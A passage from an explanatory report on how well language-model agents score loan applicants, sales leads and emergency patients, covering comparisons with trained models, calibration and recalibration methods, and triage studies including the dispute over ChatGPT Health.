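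The researchers compared MASCA with simpler uses of language models, such as a single prompt or one agent doing every task. The best MASCA team, which combined GPT-4o and o3-mini, got 60% right on 200 cases from German Credit, a public dataset often used in research. The best simpler method got 45.5%. On 2,690 cases from a second lending dataset, MASCA got 66.7% right and a single prompt got 61%.

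Dividing the work clearly helped, but the results are poor. The reported percentages imply that 132 of the 200 German applicants were good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would have been right 66% of the time. MASCA approved 58 of the 68 bad risks. On the second dataset, approving everybody would have been right about 81% of the time. Accuracy is a crude measure here, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer, but giving defaults more weight wouldn't make MASCA look good either, because it approved most of the bad risks. The comparison also included no scoring model, not even a logistic regression.

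In MASCA's defence, it used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models. Each German case also consisted of 20 table entries, with no letters or bank statements, so the agents had no information that a scoring model couldn't use. In a separate check, changing the applicant's sex from male to female changed 14 of 115 outcomes, but without rerunning the unchanged files, we can't tell how many would have changed anyway.

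### Trained scorers and prompted agents

Li Auto's systems are scoring models that use language models. They learned from hundreds of thousands of past leads with known outcomes, they receive the same kinds of input for every lead, and they return numbers that a firm can compare. The lender in the loan example could do the same by training a small language model on its 200,000 old loans, with the bank statements and letters attached, and then checking the model's probabilities against defaults, as it does with the formula. Rudin's objection to black boxes would apply in full, because nobody could tell from the weights how the model reached a score.

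MASCA's agents had no such training. Their language models contain general knowledge about credit, but nobody adjusted them to the outcomes of these loans. So the gains at Li Auto show that a scoring model can improve when it has access to the text, not that a prompted agent can replace it.

An agent can still learn from outcomes. Manzoor and colleagues built one that follows a sales call and decides after 30, 60 and 90 seconds whether the call should continue. They worked out when it would have been best to end each past call, given whether it led to a sale, and trained GPT-4.1 to make that choice. In a simulation on other past calls, two versions of the agent raised expected sales by 33% and 37%, assuming that salespeople spent the time saved on equally promising calls.

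Prompted language models have mostly done worse than trained models in direct comparisons. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three small open language models with LightGBM, a tree-based scoring model, at predicting loan repayment. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) compared a language model given a few solved examples with a random forest, another tree-based model, at predicting credit card defaults. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sorting sales conversations into five levels of buying intent.

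| Study | Measure | Prompted language model | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* | AUC | 0.61–0.67 | 0.73 |
| Datta and Prahallad | AUC | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Su and colleagues, Chinese | Accuracy | 70%, or 78% with ten examples | 94% |
| Su and colleagues, English | Accuracy | 69%, or 82% with ten examples | 93% |

The two credit studies used tables, where a language model has the least to offer. When Datta and Prahallad added the random forest's probability to the prompt, the language model's AUC rose to 0.78, which matched the forest's but didn't improve on its ranking. The result from Su and colleagues counts more against prompted models, because the input was conversation. A version of BERT, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4o after training on about 19,000 labelled dialogues. But the labels were experts' judgements of intent, which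 BERT had learned to imitate, so the result doesn't show which model would better predict purchases.

Few studies have tested prompted agents in sales. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents access to a simulated company's sales database. One group of tasks included checking leads against the company's written criteria. The best agent completed 43% of that group when it had all the details at the start, and about a third when it had to ask for them. That agent used o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. The tasks tested whether agents could follow the company's rules, not whether they could predict who will buy.

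A firm can also improve a scoring model with a language model without running the language model on each case. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes small programs in advance that turn text into features. The programs ran in five live credit-risk applications covering 2.69 million users. The paper reports KS, the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers below any one score. KS was higher with the programs than with hand-designed text features in all 15 monthly comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 1.56 percentage points.

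### What a wrong lead score costs

Ranking a hopeless lead too high wastes a salesperson's time. At the telecoms firm in Manzoor and colleagues' study, failed calls took 517 hours in a month, or 82% of the total. In the held-out sample, the 60% of calls that the model rated least promising took 55 hours and produced no sales.

Ranking a real buyer too low loses a sale, usually without anyone noticing. The cautious version of the stopping agent would have cut short at most 4 of the 132 successful calls in the sample, while the version that could stop after 30 seconds would have cut short 22. In another campaign six months later, the faster version would have kept 275 of 405 sales. The researchers still calculate a 16% gain for the firm, because salespeople could use the 217 hours saved to make about 193 new sales. That gain depends on having enough equally good prospects to call, which may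 be realistic for a telecoms firm but probably isn't for a local car dealer.

The other 130 buyers would have missed an offer they accepted. That may not matter much for an electricity contract, but someone who never hears about a cheaper loan may keep paying for an expensive one. The firm is unlikely to find the mistake in its records, because people who get no call seldom buy. A US lender must give specific reasons to an applicant it refuses, but a person it never contacted hasn't applied and gets no explanation.

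## Do an agent's probabilities match what happens?

A lender has to decide how much risk is too much, so it needs to know whether an applicant's 8% really means 8%.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a lender earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on a default. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit on a loan is:

(1 − p) × $600 − p × $5,400

The lender breaks even when this is zero, which happens at the threshold p*:

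p* = gain / (gain + loss) = 600 / (600 + 5,400) = 10%

It should approve applicants below 10% and refuse those above, as the translator's lender does. Similarly, if a call costs a seller $5 and a sale brings in $500, any lead with more than a 1% chance of buying because of the call is worth phoning.

The formula only works if p is right. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 loans an 8% chance of default. If 80 borrowers default, the lender earns $552,000 on the good loans and loses $432,000 on the bad ones, for a profit of $120,000. If 140 default, it earns $516,000 and loses $756,000, for a loss of $240,000. The AUC wouldn't reveal the error if the agent had understated everyone's risk in the same way.

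The choice of threshold can also distort comparisons between models. In Datta and Prahallad's credit card test, the language model caught 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model, although the random forest ranked the customers better. The forest would probably have caught more with a lower threshold. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit models, advises lenders to calibrate first and then set the threshold from an explicit cost ratio. In its results, the threshold mattered more than the choice among strong models.

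### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Lower is better. For the 1,000 loans scored at 8%, of which 14% defaulted:

0.14 × (1 − 0.08)² + 0.86 × (0 − 0.08)² = 0.1240

A correct prediction of 14% for every loan would have scored 0.1204. The error behind the lender's $360,000 shortfall adds only 0.0036 to the Brier score, because most of the score comes from not knowing which borrowers will default. A Brier score therefore means little without a comparison, such as the score for giving everyone the average default rate. Tiwari's corrected credit model beat that score by only 4%.

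Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the problem better. It sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed rate|

For the 1,000 loans, ECE is |0.08 − 0.14| = 0.06, or six percentage points.

But errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose the agent predicts an 8% chance of default for each of 500 freelancers and 500 salaried workers, and that 14% of the freelancers and 2% of the salaried workers default. The overall default rate is 8%, so ECE is zero. The lender makes the $120,000 it expected, but it earns $240,000 on the salaried workers and loses $120,000 on the freelancers.

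*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in Laya, a small language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. Laya's ECE was 0.073 on 1,065 synthetic items, such as support tickets. It was overconfident by 22 points on questions with many options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with a few. When the error was measured separately for each type of question and then averaged, it was 0.143, about twice as high.

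ECE is also unreliable in small samples. In their simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 0.20 by chance on 25 items and about 0.05 on 681.

Much of this research, including the Laya study, measures confidence in an answer rather than the probability of an event. An agent that is "95% confident" in recommending approval might estimate the chance of default at 9%, not 5%, and be confident because it judges that risk acceptable.

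### Token probabilities and stated numbers

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A lender can end its prompt with "Will this borrower default?" and take the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If they are 0.12 and 0.68, with the rest spread over other words, the default score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.68) = 15%.

Reading the score from token probabilities takes one call and almost no output, but the model's provider has to reveal those probabilities, and not all do. The score describes what the model is likely to write, which may differ from how often such borrowers default. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used the same method to predict whether patients would die within 90 days. It warns that rescaling the two token probabilities doesn't turn them into a calibrated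 risk.

Using the probability of a model's next word as a risk estimate works especially badly for an agent. Once an agent has written three paragraphs in favour of approval, its next word will almost certainly be "approve", whether the risk of default is 2% or 9%.

The lender can instead ask for a number, which works with any model and takes a few extra words. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues at Visa (2026) had leading language models score 10,000 payment transactions from 1 to 1,000 for a rare outcome that the company doesn't name. They used single calls with no solved examples. The researchers had selected the transactions so that the outcome had occurred in 10% of them.

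| Model | Average score, positive transactions | Average score, other transactions | Overall average (10% would be right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 | 61% | 60% | 60% |

Perplexity Decider is a "decision model", a type of product, new in 2026, that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. Its scores fell between 59% and 69% in 99.9% of cases.

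GPT-6 Astra was clearly the best, but its scores may match the true rate partly by luck. Positive transactions are extremely rare in Visa's ordinary traffic, so the same scores would be far too high there.

The probabilities that agents state also tend to be coarse. GPT-6 Astra used 266 different values for the 10,000 transactions, and Claude Opus 4.5 used fewer than 50. If several hundred loan applicants all get exactly 10%, the lender has to approve all of them or none.

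### Repeated runs and pairwise comparisons

Another method is to run the same case many times and count the answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which this gave well-calibrated confidence on questions with a right answer, but took too much computation for many uses. With 100 runs, an estimate of 10% still has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An agent that opens bank statements and checks policies has to repeat the whole investigation in each run.

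The problem is worse for a loan. The translator has a 13% chance of default, so a perfectly informed model that had to predict either "repay" or "default" would answer "repay" in all 100 runs. The share of "default" answers would be zero despite the substantial risk, because the share measures how stable the model's answer is.

Researchers disagree about which of these three signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes studies that favour each one, and shows that the way the signals are compared can change which one appears best, even when the answers are the same.

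The lender could also ask the model which of two applicants is riskier, instead of asking for a number, and combine many such comparisons into a ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models on homeless households waiting for housing and on emergency patients.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of cases. Thirty cases make 435 pairs, while 500 make 124,750. For the 500 patients, the researchers therefore sampled 40% of the pairs, or about 50,000 comparisons per run.

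Pairwise judgements can also contradict each other. A model may rate patient A as more urgent than B, B as more urgent than C, and C as more urgent than A. Pokharel and colleagues counted these circular trios and summarised them in a coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (circular trios found / the most that are possible)

They also ran the process twice and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets. Qwen was the least consistent within a run on three of them, but its rankings agreed best from one run to the next. A buyer who checked only one of these measures would therefore choose a model based on which one they checked.

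The study also reports that circular trios were about equally common in short and long lists, whereas in a standard theoretical model they become rarer as lists grow. This result was inevitable because the researchers made the shorter lists by randomly removing cases from the longer ones, which doesn't change how likely a random trio is to be circular.

Neither measure tests whether the patients at the top of the ranking were the sickest. A ranking also has no threshold. To find where a 10% risk of default falls in the ranking, the lender would have to include past borrowers in the comparisons and check what share of those ranked near the new applicant defaulted.

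### Probabilities in words

An agent's memo may give no number, only the judgement that default is "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but mostly gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

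Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent in their own answers but increased disagreement between models. If a lender changes models, the same word in a memo may therefore mean a different level of risk.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the opposite direction, which is closer to the hybrid arrangement. Nine language models received simulated output from a scoring model and chose one of seven phrases to describe it, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The settings ranged from cancer prediction to restaurant recommendations.

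The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again. But they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one, and changing only the setting could change the phrase. They did even worse at describing how certain the forecast was. Giving them the exact figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't solve the problem.

Even perfectly chosen words would be too vague for the loan decision. Default could reasonably be called "unlikely" at either 8% or 14%, but the lender makes money at 8% and loses it at 14%. A hybrid system should copy the scoring model's number into the memo and leave the adjectives out.

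### How language models' probabilities hold up in tests

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested risk scores from language models on US census data. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cruz's team found both token probabilities and stated confidence badly calibrated, typically because of overconfidence.

Ren and colleagues extended the work to 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables on subjects such as finance and medicine. They used token probabilities from single calls with no solved examples. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24. A small Llama model had a median AUC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17. GPT-4o ranked cases better, with a median AUC of 0.82.

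On many tasks, a model ranked the cases well but gave probabilities that were too high for nearly everyone or too low for nearly everyone, which is a different error from the overconfidence described earlier. The models often seemed to use the right features but the wrong overall rate for the outcome. A lender can correct this error more easily than other kinds because it is consistent.

A model's success on one task did little to predict its success on another. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between different questions about the same table. A model that predicts applicants' incomes well may still be poor at predicting their defaults. Asking the models in advance how well they would do didn't help much either.

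These models are now old, but the Visa scores show that newer ones have the same problem with scale. Visa also measured how many positive transactions each model caught at the low false-alarm rate the business accepts. None of the general-purpose models caught any. This may exaggerate their weakness, because at a very low rate a few negative transactions scored too high can use up all the permitted false alarms.

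Visa's language model, a small Llama model that Dou and colleagues trained on billions of labelled transactions, caught 38.3% of the positives. Visa's production model caught 37.5%, and the tree-based models LightGBM and XGBoost caught 8.1% and 6.5%. The tree models were at a disadvantage because they received more than 50 million merchant names as code numbers, while the language model received the names as text.

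Without such training, language models do badly on ordinary loan tables. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) had a GPT model predict the outcomes of Lending Club loans. The GPT model's AUC was 0.505, barely better than chance, compared with 0.643 for XGBoost. Even after training, a small language model can do worse than XGBoost. *V4FinBench* (2026) trained a Llama model and XGBoost to predict company bankruptcies on the same records, at most 20,000, and XGBoost ranked the companies better at every forecasting horizon.

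A single real loan shows whether the borrower defaulted, but not how likely default was. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates companies with known probabilities of default and describes them in short memos. One memo describes a healthcare company in an economic contraction, with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing. The company's true probability of default within a year is 12.3%.

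The researchers gave 16 models 25 solved examples each, then measured how far each model's probabilities were from the true ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the credit memos. Its list price was $2 per million input tokens, a hundred times that of an earlier version of Perplexity Decider. Across the benchmark's three subjects, most of the best-value models were decision models.

More examples didn't always help. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna 50 examples instead of none improved its estimates on the credit memos but roughly doubled its error on memos about the peer review of scientific papers. Without examples, its average error on the peer-review memos was about equal to the penalty for reporting 40% when the truth is 12%. With 50 examples, it was about equal to the penalty for reporting 55%.

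The memos already contain judgements such as "strong cash flow", so the benchmark leaves out the work of reading financial documents. Each probability also came from a single call to the model. None of the studies in this section followed a deployed lending agent until its borrowers repaid or defaulted.

### Recalibration

Scoring models can also need their raw probabilities corrected, as Tiwari's did. Lenders do this with recalibration, which uses known outcomes to estimate the probability that corresponds to each score. They can recalibrate an agent's scores the same way.

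The usual method is Platt scaling. The lender takes past cases that it didn't use to build the system, along with the score and outcome for each. It converts each score p to log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), then fits a logistic regression with two numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aL + b)))

Here b shifts all the scores up or down, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. In the example where 8% should have been 14%, b = 0.63 with a = 1 corrects the error. The same correction raises a score of 5% to 9%. The threshold of 10% corresponds to an original score of 5.6%, so the lender could get the same decisions by refusing everyone whose original score is above 5.6%.

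Platt scaling keeps everyone in the same order as long as its slope, a, is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to several language models' forecasts, and no model's AUC changed by more than 0.003.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. It merges neighbouring scores until the observed rates rise in steps. This can correct errors with an irregular pattern, but the merging discards detail. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one. A lender might find that all applicants with scores from 6% to 13% were given the same probability.

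Recalibration can work with few cases. *Pinocchio* (2026) cut expected calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on unfamiliar subjects with about 100 labelled answers, although it was estimating whether a language model's answers were correct. For medical risk models, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) recommends at least 500 local patients when the original sample was small or came from a different population. A lender close to its threshold needs more, because measuring a 10% default rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 loans.

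Recalibration corrects the probabilities of an agent that ranks applicants well but on the wrong scale, a pattern that Ren and colleagues often found. It can't add information, so if the agent's AUC is close to 0.5, as in the Lending Club test, the fitted coefficient *a* will be close to zero and every applicant will get roughly the average default rate.

A single correction can also make calibration worse when groups need different corrections. Khan and Misri first applied one correction to all of Laya's questions, which raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Separate corrections for each type of question halved the average error across types, from 0.143 to 0.073. On items they hadn't used for fitting, the error was 0.099, so some of the gain didn't carry over.

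### Changes that undo the correction

A correction applies only to the version of the system it was fitted to. In Visa's test, the median score was 96.5% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 2% from Gemini 3 Pro. A firm that had fitted its correction to the older model would treat 96.5% as typical, so if it switched to the newer model without refitting, nearly every transaction would look extremely safe.

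Smaller changes can matter too. Khan and Misri fitted their correction on clean text and then altered the wording of the items. Under the worst alteration, the correction kept 63% of its benefit. Dou and colleagues had to keep the input format, the software and even the hardware constant to get the same predictions from their model.

An agent's calibration can also change with its tools and the past cases added to its prompt. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the effect of tool use on agents' calibration depends on the tool. Web search, which returns noisy evidence, made the agents overconfident. In the study of 90-day deaths, adding similar past patients to the prompt lowered the predicted risks without making them more accurate. Looking up similar past loans could likewise lower all of a lending agent's predicted risks, and a lender that kept its old threshold would then approve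 applicants it meant to refuse.

The natural remedy is to run each new version on old applications whose outcomes are known, then refit the correction to its probabilities before it makes any decisions. This takes minutes for a scoring model but is slower and more expensive for an agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) lists the cost of each labelled run among the main obstacles to calibrating agents.

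The lender must also have kept the original bank statements and letters. Even then, the agent can't ask an applicant from 2023 for proof that a car loan has ended. The agent's language model may also have learned from its training text how the economy developed after 2023, which would make the agent's predictions look more accurate than they will be for new applicants.

### Late and missing outcomes

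Without usable old files, the lender has to wait for results on new loans. If default means falling 90 days behind within two years, the results for an agent launched in December 2026 won't be complete until after December 2028. The vendor will probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning, but the lender has to use older loans to work out how well they predict later defaults.

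A sales team, whose outcomes arrive much sooner, could refit its correction several times a year.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. It can fit the correction only to people it approved, so the curve above the refusal threshold is an extrapolation, though it may be accurate. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) simulated a lender with a recalibrated tree-based model, which predicted a default rate of 32–33% among refused applicants when the true rate was 32%. The true rate was known only because the applicants were simulated. An agent that refuses people for reasons found in their documents could be badly wrong about them, and the lender couldn't tell from the agent's record on approved loans.

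The lender could get the missing evidence by approving some applicants at random, as some lenders already do. If applicants whom the agent would refuse default at a rate of 13%, each loan to them loses an average of $180, so 500 such loans would cost $90,000. That is a lot for an experiment, but much less than the $240,000 that the lender lost on the 1,000 loans scored at 8%.

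## Do agents err where errors cost most? Evidence from medical triage

In the loan example, a default cost the lender nine times what a good loan earned. Triage has no such ratio, but undertriage is usually far more harmful than overtriage. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose two systems each sort 100 patients into three queues. Ten patients belong in the immediate queue, 40 in the urgent queue and 50 in the nonurgent queue. Both systems place 80 patients correctly. System A sends 20 nonurgent patients to the urgent queue, while system B sends 20 urgent patients to the nonurgent queue.

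The harm points below use the weights in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), a test of a Hong Kong system. Ranking a low-risk patient too high counts 1 point. Putting a patient in the nonurgent queue counts 2 points if they needed substantial treatment or admission, and 5 if they were critically ill.

| | System A | System B |
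|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Harm points | 20 | 40 |

The weights are a judgement, and others would choose differently. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose training penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm.

Weighted kappa is the usual summary in triage research. It measures agreement with a reference rating, corrects for chance and penalises large errors more than small ones:

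κ = 1 − (sum of w × observed cases) / (sum of w × cases expected by chance)

w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here i is the system's level, j is the reference level and k is the number of levels. An error of two levels therefore counts four times as much as an error of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.41–0.60 moderate and anything above 0.80 almost perfect.

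System A made 20 errors of one level each, so its squared errors add up to 20. Shuffling its answers at random among the patients would give 84 on average, so its kappa is 1 − 20/84 = 0.76. For system B the chance figure is 92, so its kappa is 1 − 20/92 = 0.78. Squaring removes the direction of an error, so B gets a slightly higher kappa even though it does twice the harm.

According to the survey *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), most studies treat the triage levels as unordered categories, so they penalize confusing levels 1 and 2 as much as confusing levels 1 and 5.

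In real tests, too, a model can have a high kappa and still make dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. Their weighted kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, all rated "almost perfect". Yet ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of the 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8 and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11.

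### Agreement with doctors in Thessaloniki and Lille

A much larger test used the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven language models each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. The models had to choose an ESI level and a clinic, and predict whether the patient needed admission. They all got the same prompt and could not use tools or ask questions. The reference was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency doctors had chosen when the patient arrived.

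DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the doctors, with a weighted kappa of 0.467. The paper's abstract reports 61.7% accuracy for the best models, but its results table lists 59.4% for DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa, 0.465, although it chose the doctors' exact level for only 43.6% of patients. GPT-5 Instant matched the doctors' level nearly as often (40.1%), but its kappa was just 0.176.

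DeepSeek's figures leave out the 9.6% of patients for whom it gave an unusable answer, such as a clinic that doesn't exist. A hospital would still have to triage those patients.

On average, all seven models chose more urgent levels than the doctors, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level. A cautious average can still hide serious misses. GPT-5 Instant tended slightly towards overtriage, yet it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at choosing a clinic. Its F1 score, which combines how many of a clinic's patients a model finds with how often its referrals there are right, was 0.87 for ophthalmology but only 0.19 for the shock room, where the most unstable patients go. Nedos and colleagues don't report undertriage separately for the most urgent ESI levels, where it matters most.

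We also don't know how well two doctors would have agreed on these patients. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. An accuracy of about 60% may therefore be less bad than it looks.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model at Lille University Hospital in France. One was a simple neural network that used numerical summaries of the text. Another fed the output of FlauBERT, a small French language model related to BERT, into XGBoost. The third represented patients and triage levels as points in the same space and assigned each patient the nearest level. None was an agent, and the FlauBERT system is better described as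 a scoring model that takes text as input.

Three senior emergency physicians set the reference triage levels from transcripts of nurses' interviews, without seeing the nurses' own choices. The FlauBERT system assigned the same level as the physicians for 90.0% of the 657 patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.80. It rated 4.6% of patients as less urgent than the physicians did and 5.4% as more urgent. The nurses on duty matched the physicians for only 30.3% of patients.

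These figures are probably much too favourable to the FlauBERT system. It got 100% right on the patients used for training but only about 50% on the fifth of patients held back for validation. Scoring both groups together would give 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, which is the reported result. On the held-back patients, the simple network did best, at about 72%, though the paper's figures for that network are not all consistent. Only four of the 657 patients were at the most urgent level, so even a test that excluded the training patients would reveal little about the worst kind of undertriage.

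### Adding guidelines and past cases

The Hong Kong system is closer to an agent. It uses DeepSeek-V3 in five steps:

1. It summarises the triage nurse's note.
2. It picks up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines.
3. It predicts which medical specialty will treat the patient.
4. It retrieves similar cases from a database of 3,000 past visits.
5. It weighs the guidelines, the past cases and the note, then assigns one of five levels.

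The system works from a finished note, however, and can't ask the patient anything. Wong and Wong tested it on 236 past visits to one hospital. Two senior nurses rated each case without knowing the original triage level, and a third settled their disagreements. The system's weighted kappa against these ratings was 0.902, compared with 0.801 for DeepSeek-V3 without retrieval. The two senior nurses' kappa with each other was 0.887.

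Wong and Wong also checked what later happened to 226 of the patients. They classed 130 as high-severity, meaning that they were critically ill, needed substantial treatment or had to stay in hospital.

| | High-severity patients ranked nonurgent (of 130) | Low-risk patients ranked urgent or immediate (of 96) | Harm points per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses at the time | 13 | 18 | 19.5 |
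| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 8 | 30 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval | 6 | 19 | 13.7 |

The nurses, DeepSeek-V3 alone and the full system all kept the 13 critically ill patients out of the nonurgent queue. DeepSeek-V3 alone looks slightly worse than the nurses when a missed high-severity patient counts as 2 points, but it would beat them at anything above 2.4. The full system did best on harm, though its lead over the nurses could easily be due to chance. Treatment may also have changed how severe some cases look in the records.

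Retrieval changed which patients the model undertriaged. Judged against the senior nurses' ratings, DeepSeek-V3 alone put all 46 immediate patients in the top queue but sent four urgent patients to the nonurgent queue, where the typical wait is four hours. The full system sent no urgent patients to the nonurgent queue, but it sent three immediate patients to the urgent queue, where they would wait about half an hour. The number of undertriaged patients fell from four to three, but half an hour can be too long for someone who needs treatment at once.

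### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives medical advice to the public, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published its first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and sex, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient lacked insurance. Three physicians set the correct urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

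*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies and gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of lower-risk cases. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but in one asthma scenario it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

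Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test's format influenced the headline result. The prompt required the tool to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The tool had to use only the information in the message and was told not to ask questions.

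They also traced the 52% to four of the 60 scenarios, the only ones where D was the sole acceptable answer. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 were too low. The two asthma scenarios accounted for 28 of those 33.

In the first of two studies by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, five language models answered 17 new scenarios. Their accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free answers. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none of its runs to all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

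The second study used the original 60 scenarios and six models, and its results pointed the other way:

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 scenarios | Undertriage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

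Free answers made undertriage look more common here. Every patient-style free answer counted as undertriage fell into category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In these answers, the model typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if their glucose was high or they couldn't check it. Two language models then had to convert this conditional advice into a single letter.

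Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health or repeat the 16 versions of each scenario. They also collected new answers for each format, so they can't separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring alone. The first study used scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction, and it changed several things at once. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but 23 answers are far too few to establish that the models' advice is safe in general.

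The reply shows that 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often language models miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handled the asthma scenario correctly. The tool answered C in 15 of the 16 versions of that scenario that gave symptoms but no measurements. The six models in the reply mostly chose answers less urgent than D in every format. The remaining disagreement is partly medical, because the original study treated the asthma cases as requiring the emergency department and the physician who audited the reply's answers didn't agree that they did.

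OpenAI raised a similar objection. Its spokesperson said the tool is meant for ongoing conversations in which users add context, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) also reports the company's view that the study didn't represent how people use ChatGPT.

### Whether conversation would help

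A patient can supply missing facts in conversation, but the model still has to use them. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using 475 written conversations between nurses and patients. Clinicians wrote 50 of them and a language model wrote the rest. Six models predicted the ESI level at five successive points in each conversation, reading only the text up to that point.

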